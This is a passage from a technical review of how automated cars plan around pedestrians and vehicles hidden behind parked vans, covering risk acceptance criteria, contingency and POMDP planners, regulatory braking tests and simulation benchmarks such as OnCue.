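A fleet that counts the people who step out, and records how far ahead they appear, doesn't have to estimate p and s separately, because the count gives p · s.

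Small counts leave a wide range of possible rates. If the fleet passes 2,000 vans outside schools and nobody steps out, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. A cautious planner should use the top of the range. The car would then drive slowly where it has little data, and could speed up as data accumulates.

The counts also depend on how the fleet's cars drove while collecting them. Pedestrians may step out more readily in front of a car doing 30 km/h than one doing 50, and they may learn that driverless cars always give way. A rate measured with slow cars may therefore be wrong for fast ones.

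Test scenarios cannot be used to estimate the rates either, because their makers choose them for being dangerous. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a model to predict risk, but it also generates occlusion scenarios and scores them higher when the time to collision is shorter. A network trained only on such scenes would learn where people can emerge but would greatly overestimate how often they do.

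### Acceptance criteria

A planner that accepts some risk needs a limit on it, which engineers call an acceptance criterion. In *Automated Driving Safety* (2021), Böddeker, von Wendorff and colleagues derive this limit from pedestrian accident statistics and use it to calculate how much room an automated car should leave when passing pedestrians. They call this approach "conscious risk taking" because the engineers decide in advance on a balance that drivers usually leave unstated.

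Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, publish numbers for each step. They use Swedish injury records and an estimate of total driving hours to set a minimum average time between collisions with pedestrians, which is longer for harder impacts. They also assume how often a pedestrian gets in the car's way, which is once per 1,000 hours on an urban road at 50 km/h. Dividing the time between these encounters by the minimum time between collisions gives the highest share of encounters that may end in each kind of impact.

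| Impact speed | Minimum time between impacts | Highest permitted share of encounters (50 km/h urban road) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in a million |

Engineers can then simulate the car's emergency braking from different starting speeds, find how often each kind of impact happens, and choose the highest speed that stays within every limit. Krook and colleagues describe this step, which comes from earlier work on the same criteria. Their paper adds a method for proving that if every component meets its requirements, the whole car meets its requirement.

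At 50 km/h, the invented fleet's one step-out per 100,000 km is one every 2,000 hours, half as often as Krook and colleagues assume. The car hits one in ten of these people, at an impact speed of 38 km/h. That is one impact every 20,000 hours, while the criterion allows one every 100 million hours, so the fleet exceeds the limit by a factor of 5,000. If the car drives at 40 km/h, it hits somebody at just under 20 km/h once every 25,000 hours, which is still 40 times too often for an impact at that speed. The fleet meets the criterion only if it drives at 36 km/h or below.

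Accident statistics show how often drivers hit people, but not how often someone steps out and the driver stops in time, because nobody reports those cases. Engineers can therefore base the criterion on real data, but the encounter rate remains an assumption, and an error in it makes the permitted speed wrong. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as engineers assumed, the car will hit people ten times as often as the criterion allows.

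A limit on impacts per hour allows a slower car more impacts per kilometre, because it takes longer to cover the distance. A car at 30 km/h would be allowed 1.7 times as many per kilometre as one at 50 km/h. A limit per kilometre would avoid this.

### Trading lives for traffic flow

One objection to this approach is that it weighs injuries to children against other people's time. In the invented example, slowing the fleet from 50 to 40 km/h adds 5,000 hours of travel per million kilometres and prevents 0.25 serious injuries, or one for every 20,000 hours. Slowing it further to 36 km/h adds about 56,000 hours for each injury it prevents. Somebody has to decide whether preventing an injury is worth the extra time, and the passengers who save time are not the people who get hurt.

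The usual reply is that every driver already makes this trade without saying so. Böddeker and colleagues observe that even safe drivers do not drive as safely as possible, but balance the risk of hidden pedestrians against the speed of traffic. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) also notes that human drivers often accept a small amount of risk, and that planners that accept none may fail to find any path and stop the car.

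Graubohm, Salem and colleagues show how much time a car would lose by avoiding most of the risk. They simulated a car passing three large motorhomes at a distance of 0.325 m on a street with a 30 km/h limit. With moderate assumptions, including a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s and a reaction time of one second, the car slowed to below walking pace at each motorhome and took 29.1 seconds to drive the stretch instead of 16.8. With extreme assumptions, it took 76 seconds. Under the moderate assumptions, a collision with a running child or on an icy road was still possible. They add that prudent drivers do not usually slow down this much.

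Developers who use worst-case planning make the same trade when they assume a top speed for hidden pedestrians that excludes running children. The probabilistic planner's weights quantify the risk, whereas the assumed top speed in a worst-case model leaves it out.

But the fact that drivers accept a risk does not make it acceptable. Many who pass a van at 50 km/h have probably not weighed the risk, since experiments show that even drivers who look towards a hidden place often fail to slow down for it. A developer's choice also affects thousands of cars rather than one. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), some experts discussing such cases stressed the need to balance safety with efficiency, while one described safety as a moral responsibility.

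The stronger argument for weighing the risk openly is that others can check it. A regulator can ask a company why its planner counts a serious injury as 30,000 hours and not 60,000, or where its step-out rate came from, but can't examine a driver's habits in the same way. As with worst-case limits, this works only if the company publishes the figures.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which collisions may go unprevented, and that the choice needs public debate. They also suggest removing the hidden places next to the road, for example by changing the infrastructure. On a street with no parking near the crossings, the car can see people waiting to cross, so the planner has much less need to trade speed against the risk of hitting someone hidden.

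## Planning to see more before committing

A car can often deal with a covert hazard by moving to get a better view. If a parked van hides part of the kerb, for example, moving can reveal whether anyone is there. A better view rarely helps with an overt hazard, such as a child standing on the kerb in full view, because the uncertainty is about what she will do next.

Roboticists call this active perception. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, credits Ruzena Bajcsy with describing it as purposefully choosing and controlling how a system gathers data. A car whose sensors are fixed to its body does this mostly by choosing where to drive.

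### What a change of position reveals

Suppose a child is half a metre ahead of the parked van and only 10 cm in from its outer side. A roof sensor that will pass 1.5 m clear of the van can see her from 8 m away. If the car moves a metre further out, the sensor can see her from 13 m. For a child half a metre in from the side, the same move only raises the distance from 2 m to 3 m.

Slowing down gives the car more time but delays the moment when it reaches a better view. In a simulated junction, van der Ploeg and colleagues found that the planner that braked for a possible hidden vehicle detected the real one slightly later than the planner that drove on at full speed. The delay did no harm, because the braking car was already slow enough to let the vehicle pass.

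The simplest way to make a planner seek a better view is to reward it for visibility. *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024) compares planners of this kind, in which engineers set a weight that controls how strongly the car responds to a blocked view. A detour to see more is worthwhile only if what the car sees could change what it does next, but a visibility reward can make the car swerve to look into a front garden that has no bearing on its route.

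A car can often get a better view by moving forward, which also brings it closer to its destination. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a computer model of human drivers that takes both benefits into account. The model scores each possible plan by adding the value of reaching preferred outcomes to the value of the information the plan should yield. It discounts information from unreliable observations, such as those made in the dark. Some of the researchers work at Waymo, but the model is meant to imitate people and does not describe how Waymo's cars plan.

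### A shared start and two endings

A planner can use future observations only if its plan includes what the car will do after making them. In contingency planning, the car first follows one stretch of path whatever happens. The plan then splits into two branches, one to follow if someone appears and the other if nobody does.

In the parked van example, the hidden pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s. The car is 30 m from the van's front corner, travelling at 35 km/h, and its side will pass 2 m from the point where she would come into view. The car brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s.

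A planner that assumes it will never see into the space behind the van has to avoid everywhere a pedestrian hidden there could be by the time the car arrives. The car needs 3.1 seconds to reach the corner, and in that time she could walk 6 m, right across its path. Driving more slowly gives her time to walk farther. The planner therefore finds no safe way past and plans to stop short of the van, even though she would be visible for most of those 6 m.

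A contingency planner works through the same approach as follows:

1. On the shared stretch, the car drives at 35 km/h until it is about 10 m from the corner. Anyone who steps out during this time does so in full view, and the car can still stop.
2. If someone has stepped out by then, the car follows the first branch and brakes.
3. If nobody has, it follows the second branch and drives past. A pedestrian who steps out now needs a full second to reach the car's path, and by then the front of the car has passed her.

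The car can therefore pass at 35 km/h instead of stopping. The highest safe speeds calculated earlier for passing the van already account for this response. They still fall to 10 km/h when the gap is 1 m, so contingency planning does not remove the need to slow down or move over.

In this example the car has to commit before it can tell whether the space is empty. From 10 m away, its roof sensor sees only the outer 30 cm of the space one metre beyond the van, so a child standing half a metre in is still hidden. The higher speed comes from the car's ability to respond, and it depends entirely on the 2 m/s limit. At a junction, the view usually opens up earlier, so the car may see that the road is clear before it has to choose.

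Tan and colleagues reason similarly when they search for the most dangerous vehicle that could be hidden in a scene. A hidden vehicle that would hit the car on the car's original path may pose little risk if the car can easily avoid it, so they judge how dangerous each candidate is assuming the car responds as well as it can.

### Hope for the best, prepare for the worst

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova turn this idea into a planner with a safety guarantee. Every 0.2 seconds, their software generates many candidate stretches of driving from the car's current state, then extends each with further stretches until the plans cover five seconds. It keeps only the stretches that meet two conditions. The "hope" condition is that the car hits nobody if the visible road users move as predicted and no one emerges. The "prepare" condition is that, from the end of the stretch, the car could still brake to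 a stop without hitting anyone, wherever the visible and hidden road users might have gone. The planner takes those possible positions from the reachable sets.

To limit the number of candidates, the software sorts them into 32 groups and keeps only the best in each. It then picks the plan with the least abrupt changes in acceleration and the smallest departure from the target speed. If no candidate remains, the car carries out the emergency stop it verified in the previous cycle. Such a stop is always available because the car never acts on a plan without one.

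The guarantee holds if the car starts in a safe state and the reachable sets include everything hidden road users could do. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova use traffic rules to limit those sets and assume the car detects everyone in its line of sight. They suggest treating a narrow margin of the visible area as hidden to allow for perception errors, but have not yet tested this.

In the hill-crest simulation described earlier, the car's view shrank to 15 m. If a car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, as the researchers assumed, it can stop within that distance only from about 41 km/h or less. The contingency planner slowed the car in time because it checked each later stretch against the shorter view the car would have there.

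The setup had one lane and one possible obstacle, and the planner controlled only speed. As long as an emergency stop would work, the planner chooses its plan based only on the case where no stop is needed. It does not account for how likely a stop is or how hard the car would have to brake. The researchers propose that later work weigh several possible futures by their probability.

### Planning over beliefs

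A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, includes those probabilities from the start. It is a mathematical model of a series of decisions made without full knowledge of the situation. The planner holds a belief, a probability for each possible state of the world, such as "a vehicle is behind the lorry" or "the lane is empty". Each action changes the state and yields an observation, which the planner uses to update its belief. Each step receives a reward, and later rewards usually count for less. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief.

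Suppose an automated car has to cross a main road and a parked lorry hides one lane. There is a 10% chance that a vehicle is close enough to hit the car, and engineers count a collision as being as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10% × 10,000 s = 1,000 s |
| Wait for the lorry to leave | 60 s |
| Edge forward for 3 s, then cross if clear or wait 5 s more if not | 3 s + 10% × 5 s = 3.5 s |

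A planner that ignored future observations would wait for the lorry, because edging forward does not get the car across. The POMDP planner edges forward, and the information it gains is worth 56.5 seconds. If the car could see only half of the hidden stretch and found it empty, the probability of a vehicle would fall from 10% to about 5%, and the planner would compare its options again.

Hubmann, Quetschlich and colleagues (2019), in *A POMDP maneuver planner for occlusions in urban scenarios*, applied this to junctions. Their software predicts what the car will see at each future step, with both parked and moving vehicles blocking the view. It samples many possible futures, some of which include a phantom vehicle. In simulation, the car approached hidden areas much less cautiously than a car that considered only its current view, and it drove almost as it would have with a full view.

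Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, added phantom pedestrians at crossings and bus stops. The probability that one appears has two parts. One depends on the place and falls with distance from the crossing or stop. The other is u/L, where u is how far the car's next move extends its view and L is the length of hidden path that holds one person on average. If L is 40 m and the next move reveals another 4 m, u/L is 10%. The researchers report that their planner did not get stuck where the view is very poor, as worst-case planners can.

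A more recent planner's results depend heavily on its initial belief. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a car passing an obstacle that hid a pedestrian, who might hesitate, turn back, stop in the road, speed up or rush out. Each figure below comes from 600 runs, and the times cover only runs without a collision.

| Initial belief that a pedestrian is there | Collisions | Time to pass |
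|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

With the 80% belief, the planner did far better than a rule of slowing to a constant low speed near the obstacle, which led to collisions in 41.3% of runs. But every run included a pedestrian, so 80% was close to the truth. Beside an ordinary parked van, the true probability may be one in thousands, and a planner that started from it would probably drive much like the one in the top row. Assuming 80% at every van would slow the car everywhere.

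Chen and colleagues also had to correct how the car's belief that a pedestrian was present changed over time. Before the correction, it fell to zero while the view was still blocked, as if seeing nobody in a hidden place showed that nobody was there. The car then sped up and hit the pedestrian. After the correction, the belief falls only once the car can see where the pedestrian might have been standing.

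Because people rarely behave exactly as predicted, the researchers also had the planner model some hidden pedestrians as suddenly surging forward, freezing or turning back. When it modeled 80% of the hypothetical pedestrians this way instead of none, the collision rate fell from 9.5% to 2.3%, and the car took 1.2 seconds longer to pass.

### Playing against a hidden opponent

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) treats driving past a hidden area, without needing probabilities, as a game in which a hidden road user tries to hit the car and the car tries to avoid it. The road user knows where the car is, but the car does not know where the road user is until it comes into view.

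The method solves the game backwards. For each position and speed of the car, it finds the danger zone, meaning everywhere from which a visible opponent could hit the car whatever the car did. It then finds everywhere an opponent could have reached without being seen. A plan is safe if these two areas never overlap, because the car will always see the opponent while it can still escape. In the exact version of the game, the condition is also necessary, so if every available plan fails it, a perfectly hostile opponent could force a collision.

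They compared their planner with one that avoids everywhere a hidden vehicle could reach, in three simulated scenes.

| Scene | Zhang and Fisac's planner | Planner that avoids the whole reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Crest of a hill | Kept a higher speed | Slowed more |
| T-junction with parked trucks blocking the view | Crossed ahead of the other vehicle in one run, and stopped to let it pass in another | Always froze before the junction |
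| Overtaking a truck on a two-way road | Overtook in one run, and pulled back in when an oncoming vehicle appeared earlier | Stayed behind the truck |

When overtaking, the car first dropped back, which gave it a better view past the truck. It then moved into the oncoming lane and held a steady speed until it could see the road ahead of the truck. Until then, it could still brake and return behind the truck.

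The guarantee requires perfect sensing and covers only one hidden opponent at a time. The car has to avoid the whole reachable set of any others, which brings back some of the caution. Solving the game exactly would take too long in traffic, so the software considers only a few escape manoeuvres. This overestimates the danger zone, so the car stays safe but is more cautious than necessary.

### What a better look costs

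Planning over future observations takes a lot of computing. If a planner considers three accelerations at each step, and each can end with someone appearing or not, ten steps produce about 60 million possible sequences, so most planners only sample some of them. If the chance that someone steps out is 1 in 10,000, a planner that samples 1,000 futures has about a 90% chance of never sampling one where it happens. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova raise this as an objection to sampling-based POMDP solvers. One remedy is to sample the rare cases more often and give each less weight.

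Wang and colleagues, who developed the probabilistic certificate described earlier, add that many planners guarantee safety only for the few seconds they look ahead, and that looking further ahead takes more computing. Chen and colleagues' planner needed 18 milliseconds per update on a powerful graphics card, and 89 milliseconds when it considered more candidate plans and more imagined pedestrians. Both are fast enough for ten updates a second, but the scene contained one obstacle and at most one pedestrian.

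Edging forward also puts the car in other people's way. Suppose a car is leaving a side street, and vans are parked along the main road, starting 5 m to one side of the car. To see 50 m along the middle of the nearest lane, 1.5 m out from the vans, its sensor has to come within about 17 cm of the line of the vans' outer sides. If the sensor is 2 m behind the front bumper, the bumper is then about 1.8 m into the lane, where it could block a cyclist riding beside the vans. Sensors in the front corners would greatly reduce this problem.

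Once the front of the car is in the lane, the car may not be able to stop safely. Zhang and Fisac do not count stopping in a junction or an oncoming lane as safe, because a stationary car can still be hit there. Their car enters a junction only when it could finish crossing before any vehicle that might still be hidden arrives. If the view is bad enough, the car never enters, which is partly why Wang and colleagues accept a small risk.

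Human drivers in that position creep out and rely on others to make room. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes a parked driver pulling out a little into busy traffic. A driver coming up behind may slow to let the car out or drive straight past. Zoox trains its prediction software to account for how road users affect one another in this way.

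People can respond only to what they can see, though. A van that hides a child from the car usually hides the car from the child, so she has no reason to wait. A planner that predicts pedestrians will give way to slow cars should not apply that prediction to anyone still hidden. Zhang and Fisac avoid this mistake by assuming that the hidden road user is trying to cause a collision.

### What operators have published

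Companies that run driverless cars have described how the cars behave near hidden places only in general terms, and these are the companies' own accounts. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) says that its software "might slow down as it approaches an occluded crosswalk". It also describes more cautious driving where visibility is poor, such as at junctions on hilltops, and software that treats pedestrians as likely near vehicles with open doors.

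Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* reports that Waymo taught its cars to be careful near the walls around rubbish containers in car parks, after finding that pedestrians and shopping trolleys could emerge from behind them. The car will "slowly creep ahead", said Stephanie Villegas, who led the company's staged tests.

Neither account gives a speed or mentions steering wide of a blocked view. "Might slow down" does not commit the car to slowing, since a car that slowed at one hidden crossing in ten would fit the description.

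The caution has not always been enough. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova list three collision reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA. In San Francisco, Waymo cars collided with a car hidden by a city bus in October 2023 and with a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck in February 2024. In a Phoenix collision reported in April 2024, an SUV in the next lane had hidden a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

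## Testing how automated cars handle hidden road users

Outsiders learn little from a company's assurance that its cars "might slow down" near hidden places, so they need tests. A test can measure how well a car reacts once a hidden person appears, or how well it adjusted its speed and position beforehand. In the stopping-distance formula, reaction determines the delay t and anticipation determines the speed v.

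### Why some runs need an empty street

Suppose three cars each drive 1 km along a street with one parked van. All three brake at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s. The times in the table leave out the seconds spent changing speed.

| Car | A child steps out 10 m ahead | Time for the kilometre if nobody steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at 50 km/h throughout | Hits her at about 38 km/h | 72 s |
| Slows to 35 km/h for 50 m around the van | Stops | 74 s |
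| Drives at 35 km/h throughout | Stops | 103 s |

If a child steps out in every run, the two cautious cars get the same score, and a developer can pass the test by making the car drive slowly everywhere. Only runs without a child show that one of the two cars wastes half a minute per kilometre. Those runs must include some open road, because the two cars drive identically beside the van.

Testers can measure how well a car anticipates hidden pedestrians without staging a collision or even including a pedestrian in the test. They can record the car's speed and its distance from a van at the point where a child behind the van would come into view, and check whether the car could have stopped in time. Replacing the van with a trailer too low to hide a child would show whether the car slowed because of the hidden space or only because the road was narrow. To set a pass mark, testers also need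 a standard for comparison, such as a reference driver model, which is a computer model of a competent human driver.

### Braking tests with a child dummy

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In one test, a child dummy moving at 5 km/h comes out from behind parked vehicles on the right. The car approaches at a set speed between 10 and 50 km/h and passes the test if it doesn't touch the dummy. NHTSA corrected an error in this scenario in a November 2024 *Federal Register* amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

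Large manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final, but the public has 60 days to comment, and the original dates stand until NHTSA adopts the change. NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. It has also asked for data on needless braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd when the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars. The carmakers'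 association has challenged the rule in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, runs nearly the same test. In its 2023 protocol, the child dummy also runs out at 5 km/h from behind parked cars, and the test car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. Euro NCAP scores cars rather than passing or failing them, and a car that hits the dummy can still earn points if it slows enough first. Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings for 2026, so the details may differ for newer models.

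Both programmes measure how a car reacts after the dummy appears. The tester sets the approach speed, so a car gets no credit for slowing down beforehand. The dummy also moves slowly enough for a good system to stop in time. Suppose it comes into view 1 m from the side of a car 1.8 m wide and is due to meet the middle of the car's front 1.4 seconds later. At 50 km/h, the car is 19 m away when the dummy appears, and with a 0.3-second delay it can stop in 18 m. If the dummy moved at 4 m/s, like a running child, it would come into view when the car was less than 7 m away, and the car would hit it at about 45 km/h.

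This is reasonable for emergency braking in a car with a human driver, who is responsible for choosing the speed. In a driverless car, the software chooses the speed too, and neither test checks that choice. FMVSS 127 does include a run between two parked vehicles with nobody there, but it is meant to catch needless braking, so a car that drove through at full speed would pass.

NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems, and wants tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Measuring an automated car's speed as it passes a parked van would meet all three conditions.

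### Building hidden encounters from recorded traffic

Track tests cover only a few scenes, so researchers also test planners in simulation. Some start from conditions that could expose a weakness, as Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025) do in *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*. Others start from recorded traffic, but recordings very rarely contain dangerous encounters with hidden road users. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed 33,648 short recordings from Waymo's cars. A hidden road user could have reached the car's path in 18% of them, but none contained a conflict that met the researchers' criteria. When a simulated car drove the same routes, the researchers found three such conflicts, and in each the road user was visible for at least four seconds before contact.

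OnCue therefore adds a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to the recorded traffic and controls when it comes into view:

1. A simulated reference car follows the recorded route. It responds to the recorded traffic but not to the added road user.
2. The researchers choose where the two would collide and how long the road user should be visible beforehand. If the collision is due at 5.0 seconds and the chosen time is 1.5 seconds, the road user has to come into view at 3.5 seconds.
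3. The software works backwards along the road user's route. It finds the first point that the reference car could see at 3.5 seconds, and then a starting point out of sight, for example behind a parked vehicle.
4. A neural network trained on recorded movements proposes 64 ways of moving through both points on time. The software discards any in which the road user is hidden for less than half a second or the visible time is wrong by more than 0.2 seconds.

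Depending on the type of road user, 90% to 97% of the encounters that passed these checks matched both requested times to within 0.2 seconds. Most requests failed earlier, because only 13% to 23% had a usable hidden starting point. Older generators search for movements that cause a collision and don't control when the road user becomes visible. When the researchers gave five older generators the same starting points for vehicles, the best one matched the requested visible time in 42% of cases, compared with 93% for OnCue.

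### Reactive and Anticipatory tests

The researchers then sort the encounters by whether the reference car could have avoided a collision. Their software tries up to 1,316 manoeuvres, including braking, swerving and changing lanes. A test is Reactive if at least one manoeuvre prevents a collision when the car begins it as the road user comes into view. It is Anticipatory if no manoeuvre works at that point but one would have worked had it begun earlier, at the point where the car would have seen the road user if the vehicles in between were transparent.

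The search uses advance knowledge of how everyone will move and starts each manoeuvre without delay, which no real car can do. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, only 85% of the Reactive tests had a safe manoeuvre, and with 0.5 seconds only 78% did. A car that only reacts therefore cannot pass some of the tests labelled Reactive.

The Anticipatory label also depends on the reference car's speed. When the researchers cut its target speed by 20%, only 54% of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests kept their label, and nearly all the others became Reactive. Slowing beside a van should have the same effect.

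Without these labels, the cause of a planner's crash is easy to misread. One common method selects scenes in which a planner collides when its view is blocked but not when it can see everyone. Ma, Song and colleagues applied it to 515 encounters and kept 56. In 35 of those, a car could still have avoided the collision after the road user appeared, so the planner reacted too slowly or poorly and did not necessarily fail to anticipate the road user.

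### How the planners did

The researchers tested five planners. The basic one uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A slow version cuts the desired speed to 30% of the basic version's, and an occlusion-aware version adds phantom road users near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. PDM-Closed simulates several candidate plans and follows the one with the best score. LatentDriver is a neural network trained on recorded driving.

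The table shows how often each planner hit the hidden pedestrian. In a masked view, the planner receives no data on hidden road users, while in an unobstructed view it receives data on them as if the vehicles in between were transparent. The last column gives the typical distance the car covered in four seconds in the Anticipatory scenes with the pedestrian removed.

| Planner | Reactive, masked | Anticipatory, masked | Anticipatory, unobstructed | Distance with nobody there |
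|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.5% | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Slow | 0.2% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Occlusion-aware | 0.4% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 26.0% | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 69.7% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The basic planner's 100% follows largely from the test design, because the reference car uses the same formula and, in an Anticipatory test, that car cannot avoid a collision once the pedestrian appears. The fall to 7.2% with an unobstructed view is more informative. It shows that the planner would have avoided most of these pedestrians if it had received data on them earlier.

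An unobstructed view made no difference to LatentDriver. The researchers think this is because its input covers only an 80 by 20 m area around the car, so it may receive no data on a person in plain view further to the side. The comparison therefore cannot measure how well LatentDriver anticipates. Its high collision rate on the Reactive tests is the clearer result, because a safe manoeuvre was available in all of them.

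The occlusion-aware planner did worse than the slow planner in the pedestrian scenes, covering less distance when nobody was there and still hitting twice as many pedestrians. In the scenes with hidden vehicles, it covered about a third more distance than the slow planner (49.3 m against 36.7 m) but collided more often (16.0% against 11.1%). Where a planner places phantom road users and how they behave evidently matter as much as whether it uses them.

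The empty runs in OnCue use the same scenes without the added road user. They measure the downside of caution near hidden places, but they do not include separate stretches of open road, where a planner that slows only when necessary would outperform one that is always slow.

### Zero collisions in sixteen tests

The slow planner had no collisions in one small group of pedestrian tests. Of the 644 tests, 61 were Anticipatory pedestrian tests, and the pedestrian started from a standstill in only 16 of those. The researchers ran these 16 tests with a masked view, both with the pedestrian stepping out at a fixed moment and with the pedestrian stepping out when the approaching car reached a certain position and speed.

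| Planner | Collisions, fixed moment | Collisions, triggered by the car |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Slow | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Occlusion-aware | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PDM-Closed | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| LatentDriver | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

When the simulated pedestrian steps out at a fixed time, a slow car may avoid a collision only because it arrives after the pedestrian has crossed. Real pedestrians don't step out at set times, and a car that arrives too late to hit one may meet another. The triggered runs, in which the pedestrian steps out as the car approaches, are therefore the fairer test of caution. Even zero collisions in 16 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 17%.

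Under a stricter measure, a run succeeds only if the pedestrian steps out and the car hits nobody, breaks no road rules and is not late. Across all 61 Anticipatory pedestrian tests, the slow planner avoided the pedestrian in 88% of runs but succeeded in 6%, while the occlusion-aware planner avoided the pedestrian in 76% and succeeded in 10%.

The slow planner had a low collision rate, but it covered 42% less distance than the basic planner in the scenes of the 61 tests when nobody was there. That corresponds to driving at about 22 km/h instead of 37 km/h, whether or not anything blocked the view.

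### Passing first, and training on the tests

A car can also avoid a collision by passing before the hidden road user arrives. The researchers built 291 situations in three versions, with the hidden road user visible for one, two or three seconds before the planned contact. PDM-Closed used the extra time, and its collision rate with cyclists fell from 59% at one second to 6% at three. LatentDriver's rose by 16 percentage points. In many of the one-second versions, LatentDriver was ahead of the reference car and had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. A test with a single visible time would have counted this as a good response.

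Ma, Song and colleagues also trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres and compared it with a copy trained on ordinary recordings alone. In 484 Reactive tests, the added training cut collisions from 78% to 24%. However, the distance covered in eight seconds with nobody there fell from 71 m to 58 m, and collisions with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6%. To find out how much of the gain came from slower driving, they slowed the copy trained on ordinary recordings until it covered the same distance. Slowing alone produced 57% of the improvement, and the rest seems to come from better-timed responses.

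### Searching for the worst case

*I Know You Can't See Me*, from 2021, is an early attempt to generate large numbers of collisions caused by blocked views. Kahn and colleagues used recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction and inserted extra vehicles that blocked drivers' views. They modelled the traffic as a hypergame, a game in which the players may disagree about who is playing. Each simulated driver chose the best move given the vehicles it could see and ignored the rest. The recordings alone produced 2 such collisions, and the inserted vehicles raised this to 80.

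Of the 80 collisions, 78 happened in left turns. In 69, a driver had followed another turning vehicle without checking for oncoming traffic. The time between first sight and impact averaged 1.65 seconds and ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. Kahn and colleagues compare this with an average human response time of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves almost no time to brake. An automated car with a delay of 0.3 seconds could brake for the remaining 1.35 seconds and slow by about 34 km/h, which may be enough to stop a turning car. The results therefore apply more to human drivers than to today's automated cars, and they come from only one junction.

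Tan and colleagues (September 2026) search for the hidden vehicle most dangerous to an automated car. Their software starts from the positions that the car's memory has not ruled out and looks for a legal path that hits the car on its current route. It then finds the car's best response and scores it for progress and comfort, with 100 for an undisturbed trip. It keeps the hidden vehicle that produces the lowest score and repeats the process against the car's new route until the score stops falling.

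In six of eight Waymo scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the car on its original route. The car could avoid all six by changing its plan, with scores between 85 and 96. In the other two scenes, the search found no such vehicle, but it tries only a limited number of paths, so one may exist.

The method lets the car respond before it could see the hidden vehicle, so a collision that counts as avoidable here may need a manoeuvre that only a car with an unobstructed view would begin in time. In OnCue's terms, the six scenes could be Reactive or Anticipatory, and the search does not show which.

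### What simulation leaves out

OnCue's planners receive exact positions for everyone in view, so the tests do not measure detection errors. The recorded traffic also cannot react, so a recorded car will drive into an automated car that slows down unexpectedly in front of it. In 124 of the 644 tests, the added road user's path overlapped with that of a recorded one. When the researchers replayed 148 real encounters, the version of LatentDriver trained on safe manoeuvres collided with the relevant road user in 23% of runs, against 3% for the other version. The difference almost disappeared once they let following vehicles brake. Track tests with real sensors and brakes avoid some of these problems but cover only a handful of scenes.

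Simulated tests cannot show how often hidden people step out on real roads. The collision rates in OnCue are shares of generated encounters, so they depend on the mix of encounters, which does not come from real traffic. In the Reactive tests, the basic planner hit 6.5% of pedestrians after the researchers weighted each kind of test by how many the generator could produce. Without the weights, on nearly the same tests, it hit 18.8%, partly because the sample contained many encounters in which the pedestrian was visible only very briefly.

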